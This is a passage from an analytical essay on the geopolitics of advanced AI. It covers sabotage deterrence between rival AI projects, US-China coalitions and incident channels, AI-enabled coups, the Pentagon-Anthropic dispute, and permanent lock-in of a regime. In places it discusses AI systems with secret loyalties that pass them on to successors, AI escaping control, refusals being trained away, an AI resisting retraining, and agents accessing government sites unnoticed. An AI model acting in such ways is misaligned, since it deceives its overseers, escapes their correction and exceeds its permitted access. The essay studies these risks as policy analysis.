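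They argue that a rival has reason to act against the project whether or not it stays under control, because the leader could use a superintelligence it controls to dominate the rival, and one it doesn't control would threaten everyone. They also think states can already threaten sabotage, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get at it.

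The threat is supposed to escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if those failed, strikes on data centres. In extreme cases it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The aim is to stop a dangerous project with as little escalation as possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against the plan for a single dominant project. An American compound in the desert would be visible to satellites, open to attack, and staffed partly by Chinese nationals, since many of the best researchers are Chinese. They don't believe Beijing would wait quietly for the project to finish. They note that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both precedents show that people under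 pressure consider such attacks, though neither led to one.

MAIM is another way to gain the time that advocates of a coalition want from a lead. All the major powers would hold back because each could damage the others' projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this would slow both sides down, so they don't count it as a form of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a temporary standoff. They argue that states would have a reason to accept inspections during it, and perhaps to build joint off-switches, because proving that a project is harmless makes an attack on it less likely.

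### Where the threat could fail

The first problem is detection, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying, though they call the idea speculative. Without something like it, a state would have to rely on spying to learn about the most advanced models, which companies have not yet released.

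The red line is also hard to place because AI progress is gradual, unlike a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to improve itself. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research, but the difference may be hard to see from another country. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of the feedback loop may already be visible in engineers' use of AI to write code. A government that wanted to avoid provoking its rivals could remove people from the process a few at a time, so that no single step would clearly justify an attack.

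Covert sabotage may fail as a deterrent, because a victim that mistakes it for a software fault has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues favour it partly because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes an attack easier to hide. But they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A country that mistakes an ordinary fault for sabotage may retaliate against one that did nothing.

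The risk of retaliation also affects when a rival would attack. In the worked example, sabotage that means a loss of 0.05 for the rival is worthwhile once the chance of dominance passes 14%, which is why MAIM could stop a project early. If sabotage has an even chance of starting a war in which the rival loses another 0.2, its expected loss is 0.15 and the threshold rises to 43%. The rival would then let the coalition get much closer to dominance before acting, leaving both sides less time to resolve the crisis.

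Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. But they also want developers to protect their model weights from terrorists and small hostile states. It is difficult to keep terrorists out while leaving the same project open to interference by a foreign intelligence service.

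Even successful sabotage may achieve little. Destroying one data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere, or what the researchers have learned. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) criticises the plan, MAIM. Still, MAIM could affect how both sides behave without being reliable. A coalition that thought it had a 30% chance of losing its main data centre would have a reason to reassure its rivals, but the same threat would give those rivals a reason to fear that the coalition was secretly building a second one.

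A larger coalition may deter war because an attacker might have to fight all its members, and the table shows that an attacker is more hesitant when war would harm it more. But a larger coalition is also more likely to become dominant, and it has more places to sabotage. A Chinese government might be willing to interfere with a site in a smaller member state but not one in the United States.

### Would clear superiority keep the peace?

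Advocates of dominance can answer that attacks become pointless once the leader is far enough ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a guarantee that it won't interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology. He expects them to agree because they will know they can't win. He also wants the deal to prevent last-ditch attempts at sabotage.

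The best support for this view comes from research on unipolarity, a world in which one great power is far stronger than the rest. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the United States was so powerful after the Cold War that no other state could sensibly challenge it. In his view, this removed the struggle for first place that had caused many earlier wars and made it harder to misjudge who would win.

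A balance of power has a poor record too. Two fairly evenly matched alliances went to war in 1914. During the Cold War, the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly, but they backed opposing sides in Korea and Vietnam and came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Rendall and colleagues worry that both sides might expect to win, and this concern applies most strongly when the two are nearly equal. So keeping China and the United States level in AI would not guarantee peace.

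In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro accepted that unipolarity makes war between great powers unlikely, but denied that it is peaceful overall. He pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. A dominant power can attack weaker states that resist it, as the United States did in Iraq, because no other great power can protect them. This gives those states a strong reason to get nuclear weapons. A coalition that dominated through AI might have a similar effect on North Korea or Iran, even if China gave up competing.

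Both scholars were describing a world that one country already dominated. The United States became dominant because the Soviet Union collapsed, so Moscow never had to choose between attacking and watching an American project overtake it. The 1990s are therefore weak evidence of how China would behave while a coalition was building a decisive lead. Even after the collapse, Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A rival would lose that ability under the kind of dominance Aschenbrenner has in mind.

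The timing of the coalition's offer is also a problem. In the worked example, the rival has the strongest reason to attack when it is sure the coalition will otherwise win and an attack could still succeed. If the coalition makes its offer then, it is asking for trust when its promises are least believable. If it waits until no attack could succeed, it no longer needs to make a generous offer. A deal would be more credible earlier, while each side could still hurt the other, but the coalition would then have to give up some of the dominance it was seeking.

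### How China has responded to Western coalitions

So far, Beijing has answered American-led AI coalitions with criticism, trade measures and a rival organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). A month later, it had 38 signatories (*China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). China's legislature has since ratified the treaty, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing described by Mchunu (*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

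Xi Jinping argued at the founding summit that AI should not become "a solo performance by a single country". A Chinese position paper for the United Nations that month said countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of development.

The American draft letter on choosing sides became public in August. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a republished Reuters report, quotes the letter's central line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter doesn't name China, but Reuters described its aim as starving China of resources in the race for the most advanced AI.

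Chinese commentators took it the same way. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies. He accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to divide the world market and contain China, and predicted the attempt would fail because most countries want room to make their own choices. Hu Qimu, who helps run a Chinese forum on the digital economy, argued that American AI companies need China's factories and industries to make money from their technology.

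Hu's point bears on the risk of war as well as profits. Trade gives both sides more to lose from a war. If Pax Silica succeeds in reducing its members' dependence on China, and China does the same in return, each will have less to lose. In the worked example, when the loss from war falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the rival's threshold falls from 57% to 43%.

These statements are aimed partly at countries that have not yet picked a side, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think in private. Still, the complaints are about markets, supply chains and sovereignty. None is about American AI threatening China's nuclear deterrent, which is the belief that would make a preventive attack rational. China can also retaliate without attacking. It used its near-monopoly on critical minerals against the United States in the tariff war that began in 2025, and Reuters reports that it is considering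 limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

WAICO gives China a group of partners but little protection against a coalition that is ahead in AI. Its announced work focuses mostly on cooperation and help for developing countries, and China has promised those countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. WAICO is open to new members, but the United States has not joined.

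Smaller countries may keep the two blocs from separating completely. Kazakhstan, the only state known as of August to have joined both, has minerals that the United States wants. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. States in this position have a reason to oppose a complete split, though the American letter would make it harder for them to stay in both blocs.

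### The US-China incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement uses the ordinary term but is otherwise almost identical (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

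The agreement came with a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

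The channel could help most with accidents. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese networks, the United States would want China to know quickly that the attack was not deliberate. China would have good reason to believe the warning, because the admission would be embarrassing. The channel could also help if a training run failed and the developer suspected sabotage.

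The hotline can do much less about the commitment problem. A coalition would deny planning to dominate China whether or not the denial was true, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from hearing it over the hotline. Inspections or limits on the size of projects would be more convincing, but the September announcements included neither.

Even the U.S.-China channel's role in handling accidents was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

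## Does pooling control make it easier for a few people to seize power?

A coalition that avoided war could still lose control of its AI to an insider, such as a president, a general or the head of the project. Pooling control reduces the number of projects, which leaves fewer rivals to expose or resist an abuse. But a joint project has more owners than a company or a national programme, and each has a reason to watch the others. Most of the research is about the number of projects, and it suggests that a single project would make it easier to seize power. How much easier depends on courts, legislatures and company boards, whose record in 2026 was mixed at best.

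### Why seizing power has needed many people

Coups can fail when the plotters have weapons but not enough people willing to obey them. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers across the country went on strike, and he gave up within five days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed in three days.

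Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on civil servants and ordinary workers, as well as the soldiers and police in Amodei's argument, so some power stays spread through society whatever the constitution says. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development could do all these people's jobs. A coup might then need only a handful of people, or one, and could happen in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, the same people a government-backed project would bring together.

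### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, especially in the armed forces. Militaries will probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but fear of a rival could push them to deploy these before the safeguards are ready. A head of state could then insist that the machines put his orders above the law. Even without armed robots, AI officials could help a leader watch, censor and target opponents until elections no longer threatened him. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him, which is one reason such a regime might last.

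Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Anyone who wanted an army loyal to them personally would then have to corrupt more than one provider's systems. A country with a single AI project could not follow this advice unless it bought from abroad.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person or a small group while appearing to serve the law and the public. A developer could copy a few such systems into an entire workforce, which is impossible with human spies. Officials or foreign agents might introduce these loyalties, but the leaders of AI projects are the greater danger, especially once AI has replaced most of their staff. No employee would then be able to notice or refuse, and systems that already obeyed the leader could build the same loyalty into their successors.

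Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and so could rival companies, whose engineers have the skills and a motive to find them. But competition also gives the head of a company in a close race a good excuse to skip the checks.

The last danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few people in the project or the government might have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had much weaker AI. They could use it to gain power step by step until they were strong enough for a coup. The danger depends on how far their capabilities exceed their opponents'. A legislature with equally good AI could use it to work out what the president was planning and how to stop him.

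Davidson and colleagues therefore want projects to share frontier systems with several groups. This conflicts with the security argument for keeping few copies of the model weights. A project could instead let courts, legislators and auditors use the model on its own computers, but it could then cut off their access. Good safety decisions can also create exclusive access. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview protected the public from cyberattacks but left a small group with tools that nobody else had.

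### One Western project or several?

Two of the three researchers, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also wrote the Forethought merger study discussed earlier, which covers security and the concentration of power as well as racing. They treat Western projects as essentially American, so they use "centralisation" to mean merging American projects or closing all but one. They find that only two of the main effects have a clear direction.

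| What changes | Effect of having one project | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western projects | Less | Regulation might restrain the race without a merger |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Both countries might speed up or slow down |
| Security against theft | Unclear | A single project would attract more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | More | Good rules might limit the project's power |

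Fewer sites are easier to guard, as the earlier example of theft showed. But a very large project could have so many staff and buildings that thieves had more ways in than at several smaller projects combined. Attacks might also start earlier, before its defences were ready. Instead of merging projects, governments could provide or require strong security at every company. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger reason to try.

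A single project would concentrate power for several reasons. It would hold resources that competitors would otherwise divide among themselves. No Western rival could expose its misconduct, or win over its customers by proving that its own AI was not biased towards its makers. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models soon and cheaply, so without it the rest of society would probably have weaker AI. Since there is only one president and a limited number of senior officials, the government could involve itself much more closely in one project than in five. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other.

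Rules could reduce these effects by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and by barring it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But without competitors, the project wouldn't lose customers by withholding its models, so it would share them only because the rules required it to. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power.

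They think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though they describe themselves as very uncertain. They expect a merger to do little to make the race safer, while increasing the risk of a coup and leaving fewer people with a say in the future. This judgement depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who put that risk at 50% would care more about ending the race. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well matters more than the number of projects.

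They also mention a case in which a merger would spread power more evenly across the world. If competing American companies were about to get so far ahead that the United States could dominate everyone, merging them into a slow, bureaucratic project might let China keep up.

### Is every extra project another gamble?

Some critics reply that any project's leaders might abuse it to seize power, so having more projects makes an attempt more likely. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance that its leaders will try. The chance of at least one attempt is then 10% with one project and about 61% (1 − 0.9⁹) with nine.

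But an attempt to seize power can fail. If one of nine projects tries, the other eight have comparable AI and strong reasons to stop it, whereas a sole project would face nobody with comparable AI. The last column of the table shows how effective rivals would have to be at stopping an attempt to make several projects as safe as one, assuming that a monopolist's attempt always succeeds.

| Projects | Chance that at least one attempts a seizure | Share of attempts that rivals must stop |
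|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – |
| 2 | 19% | 49% |
| 3 | 27% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 79% |
| 9 | 61% | 88% |

So the objection has some force. Nine projects are safer than one only if rivals stop nearly nine attempts in ten, and they might fail to if one project had pulled well ahead through an intelligence explosion. Rivals would need to stop a smaller share of attempts if there were about three projects, which is close to the number of American companies now at the frontier.

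A monopoly might also change the 10% chance of an attempt. A project that is about to become the most powerful organisation in the world will attract people who want that power, and its leaders will hear less criticism once they have no competitors. If this raised the monopoly's chance of an attempt to 20%, three projects would be as safe as one even if rivals stopped only 28% of attempts. If careful vetting instead lowered it to 5%, rivals would have to stop 83%.

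The benefit of having several projects depends on how independent they are of the government and of one another. A president who pressured every company into giving him the same obedient AI would turn nine gambles into one, with no independent rival left to resist him. Competing companies might also collude.

Another argument for a merger is that a single project would be slow, giving safety researchers more time. But bureaucracy slows safety work as well. This is a better reply than pointing to the speed of the Manhattan Project, as critics often do. That project created a large bomb programme where there had been almost none, so it is weak evidence about merging companies that are already moving fast. Whoever is in office when the merger happens will also probably choose the people in charge, so someone who likes the idea of a well-run public project may reasonably oppose one that the government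 of the day would set up.

### The danger from obedient AI

People can use superintelligence to seize power only if they can control it. They gain that control only as developers get better at alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that better alignment therefore involves a trade-off. It makes an AGI less likely to try to disempower humanity, which a misaligned AGI might do because power is useful for almost any goal. But it also helps owners who want to dominate everyone else, because they can't carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that doesn't reliably follow it.

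The size of the danger depends on whom the AI serves. An AI that gave proper weight to everyone's interests would not help one group oppress another. One that served a single company or government would protect outsiders only as much as its owners chose. A coalition would widen the group the AI serves but still leave out most of the world. Adding owners could even increase the danger if each could give the AI orders separately, so a joint project would need to require several members' approval for the most dangerous orders.

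Current training methods protect against misuse by customers better than misuse by owners. Developers use human ratings, or an AI's judgements based on written principles, to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness training makes a model better at following instructions, and harmlessness training makes it refuse some of them. But anyone with full access to the model can remove the refusals, without removing its skills, through a small amount of further training. Anthropic researchers introduced training on written principles in 2022 and acknowledged that it could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

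Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that developers should leave AI misaligned. Alignment comes in degrees, so it may be possible to prevent an AI takeover without making the AI perfectly obedient to its owners. They also recommend control methods that limit the damage an uncooperative AI can do, since these don't depend on making it more obedient. Above all, they want whoever owns the AI to be well governed.

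An AI that refused illegal orders from anyone, including its owners, could provide the same check as the soldiers who refused in 1991. But someone would have to write the rules it followed, and a president might change the law before giving the order. The AI would also have to resist attempts to retrain it, which is alarming if its values are wrong, because people couldn't correct it. The more a project relies on its AI to resist bad owners, the more confident it has to be that the AI's judgement is sound.

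### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military AI may do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

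In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Wherever the law has not caught up with what AI can do, a promise to use AI only lawfully rules out very little.

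At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

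The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also noted that the government was discussing further work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

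On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In April the same court had declined to suspend the label, partly because it did not want to manage military procurement during a war. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case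 Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon's side has a serious democratic argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and a company that could veto military operations would be a dangerous concentration of power. This is a good reason for legislatures to set the limits, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that asked for two restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

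The courts were an independent but slow check on power. The California ruling came six months after Trump's order, and the appeals court left the Pentagon's other label in place. If capability doubled every month during an intelligence explosion, as in the earlier illustration, AI would become 64 times as capable in six months.

Having several AI companies both helped and hurt Anthropic's effort to limit how the Pentagon used AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors that had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal could not prevent the uses it objected to. But Anthropic had enough other customers to risk a public dispute, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. In a single government-owned project, the objector might have been an official whom the government could quietly replace.

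### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the leaders of the main American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories included executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company would strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of its own board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The text allows that Congress might later turn some of these steps into law.

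External audits could help, particularly if auditors looked for hidden loyalties and reported who had access to the strongest models. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority would receive the auditors' reports or be able to impose penalties. If an auditor discovered that a chief executive was misusing the company's AI, it would tell the board, and the board could keep the finding secret.

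Boards are a weak check on the people most likely to misuse an AI company. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors serve with his approval. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. The employees decided the outcome because the company could not run without them. If the board of a mostly automated company dismissed its head, the outcome would depend on whether the AI obeyed the board.

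Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies without the company noticing. These were accidents, and a deliberate plot to seize power would be harder to find. The accord would be more useful if auditors also had to report to a regulator or Congress.

The accord does nothing about abuse by the government. An auditor who found that a company had built AI with a special loyalty to the president would report this to that same company. The president might also have appointed the committee that oversees the arrangement.

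### Democratic decline in likely member states

Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies relies on their courts, elections and legal limits to prevent abuse. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of these protections are weakening in the countries most likely to join. The report comes from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which combines the judgements of thousands of experts into scores for each country. Its main index covers election quality, civil liberties and the checks that legislatures and courts place on the executive.

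The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. Its democracy score fell by 24% in one year and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in more than a century. This matters because Congress would have to write the rules for a national or joint AI project and investigate any abuse. The scores for elections remained stable, so voters could still replace the people in charge.

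Nord and colleagues also add Italy and the United Kingdom to their list of countries becoming less democratic, which includes seven members of the European Union. They already class India, which signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, as an autocracy. V-Dem's ratings rely on expert judgement, and some critics will think they are too harsh on governments those experts dislike. The data end in 2025 and do not measure control over AI. But even a government that disputed its own score would have reason to worry about its partners' future leaders.

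A country's present form of government is therefore an unreliable test for membership in a project that may last decades. A coalition would need to decide in advance what happens if a member stops being a democracy. The United States, whose score has just fallen sharply, would hold 52% of the votes under Forethought's plan for a joint project.

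## Could a coalition's rule become permanent?

Past regimes have ended when their leaders died, their officials lost faith or other states defeated them. Advanced AI could remove many of these threats, so a dominant coalition might be able to keep its rulers, laws or values in place for as long as it liked. To do so, it would have to overcome its rivals, stay united and build AI that reliably followed instructions.

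### What has ended past regimes

In *1984*, George Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, a popular revolt, a strong and discontented middle class, and loss of its own will to govern. The economist Bryan Caplan builds on this list in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi Germany fell only through military defeat, since Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. By 1985 the Soviet leadership had few reliable veterans of Stalin's time left, and it chose the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev that year. The state collapsed six years later.

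Caplan denies that economic failure brought down these Communist regimes. Their rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. But poverty mattered indirectly, because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

| What has ended regimes | What advanced AI could change | What could still go wrong for the rulers |
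|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Much longer lives, or an AI that imitates the leader | Rivals fight over who controls the copy |
| Defection by officials and soldiers | Machines do their jobs | Someone builds a hidden loyalty into the machines |
| Popular revolt | Constant surveillance and automated police | Opponents hack the system |
| Outside rivals | A lead large enough to disarm them | A rival catches up or keeps its nuclear deterrent |
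| Economic decline | Growth that doesn't need willing workers | The AI pursues a bad plan very efficiently |

### Why a world without rivals is more dangerous

Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes face a dilemma over contact with the outside world. If they allow it, future leaders see a better way of life and may lose faith in the system. If they cut themselves off, they miss new ideas and fall behind, until other countries can remove them at little risk. A world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other country to fall behind and no freer one for its leaders to compare it with.

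North Korea suggests that a prosperous neighbour is not always enough to bring down a dictatorship. The Kim family has passed power down twice, despite the example of South Korea across the border. This doesn't refute Caplan's argument, because he expects isolation to fail only in the long run, but it shows that the failure can take generations.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. The estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. These numbers are admittedly guesswork, and they fit poorly with Caplan's view that a world government will probably emerge over the next few centuries. Even if the chance of that were only 50%, the 25% figure would put the overall risk at 12.5% or more.

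A permanent tyranny could also be bad at preventing other catastrophes. People who fear their ruler hide bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers might report problems more honestly, unless the ruler had trained them to flatter.

### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years or longer. It defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. Society can still change after lock-in, as long as the range of likely outcomes stays narrow.

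William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant coalition that wants its constitution to last. To make it last, the coalition has to preserve the constitution's goals, enforce them and protect the system from shocks.

**Preserving the goals.** A written constitution can survive for centuries while judges change what it means. The coalition could instead train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then store copies in several places. The AIs in use might change as they learned, so the coalition would periodically load a stored copy of the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

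Extra copies protect very well against random errors. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the majority decides which version is correct. The chance that most copies are corrupt is about one in 3,400 with three copies and about one in three million with seven.

But copying gives no protection against a mistake in the original. If the coalition had trained the AI to pursue goals slightly different from those the constitution was meant to set, every copy would have the same error. An attacker who could reach all the copies would also defeat the system. And an AI from 2030 would struggle to judge a case in 2300 involving kinds of minds or property that nobody had imagined when it was built. It would have to learn about them first, and learning might change its goals.

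The AI could enforce the constitution by governing directly, or the coalition could design all its military and police machines to obey the constitution and ask the AI about unclear cases. These machines would also stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI, so permanent arrangements don't require a single world power.

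The difficult part is setting up the system. Every member would have to place its own forces under it, and any of them could back out until the last one had done so. A US president would have to hand command of the American military to a machine that might someday refuse an American order. Amadori and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether even a single state that won an AI race could remain stable internally.

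**Surviving shocks.** Advanced AI could predict many natural disasters and political threats, and copies of it in distant places could survive the rest. Once there was little left to invent, new inventions would also stop upsetting the order. But the coalition would first have to survive all those inventions, including new weapons and unusually persuasive ideologies. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to compress this period into years or decades, but that would also make it more turbulent.

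To last a very long time, a regime would need a very low risk of collapse each year. With a 1% annual risk, it would have a 50% chance of surviving 69 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need to keep the annual risk to about 0.01%.

A coalition's rule could become permanent without being this reliable at the start, provided its security improved quickly enough. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use 10 secure years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each period carries a 10% risk of collapse, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, or about 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

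For a coalition's rule to become permanent, its leaders would also have to keep wanting to hold power. MacAskill thinks many would, because power helps people protect whatever they value. A committed democrat might refuse to give up power for fear that a fascist would win it next.

Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) he calls his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says such a regime would face a tall order, since it would have to control much of the world and then suppress outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

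### Would a world authority have to be a tyranny?

Bostrom argues that a singleton could be good because it could solve problems that separate powers can't. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and prevent a wasteful rush to seize resources in space. If states agreed to create one before a technological breakthrough, it could also stop a single country or small group from using that breakthrough to dominate everyone else. It could be as varied internally as a liberal democracy, and might deliberately keep different kinds of societies going so that a failure in one didn't spread.

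The danger of rule by a single coalition is that everyone would depend on it to govern well. When a country is badly governed today, other countries can overtake it or show its people something better, and some of its people can leave. Bostrom accepts that a bad singleton would remove these protections. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasises the loss of the option to emigrate, since people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

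Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's system does. Caplan replied that a world government could only begin democratically, because modern communications would stop the first country with a breakthrough from keeping its monopoly long enough to subdue the rest. If that is right, avoiding world government is the safer choice. But if an intelligence explosion could give one project a decisive lead within months, the alternative to a democratic world authority might be an undemocratic one, which would make Bostrom's suggestion much stronger.

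Older arguments about world government assumed limits on what rulers could enforce. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, but expected it to collapse into anarchy because laws lose their force as a state grows. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that people denied recognition as equals will keep struggling for it, so only a world state that recognises everyone can be stable. Automated police could enforce the law equally well everywhere, which would remove Kant's reason for expecting a despotism to collapse. They could also leave excluded groups unable to resist, so the unjust orders that Wendt considered unstable might last too.

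### Rulers, values and institutions

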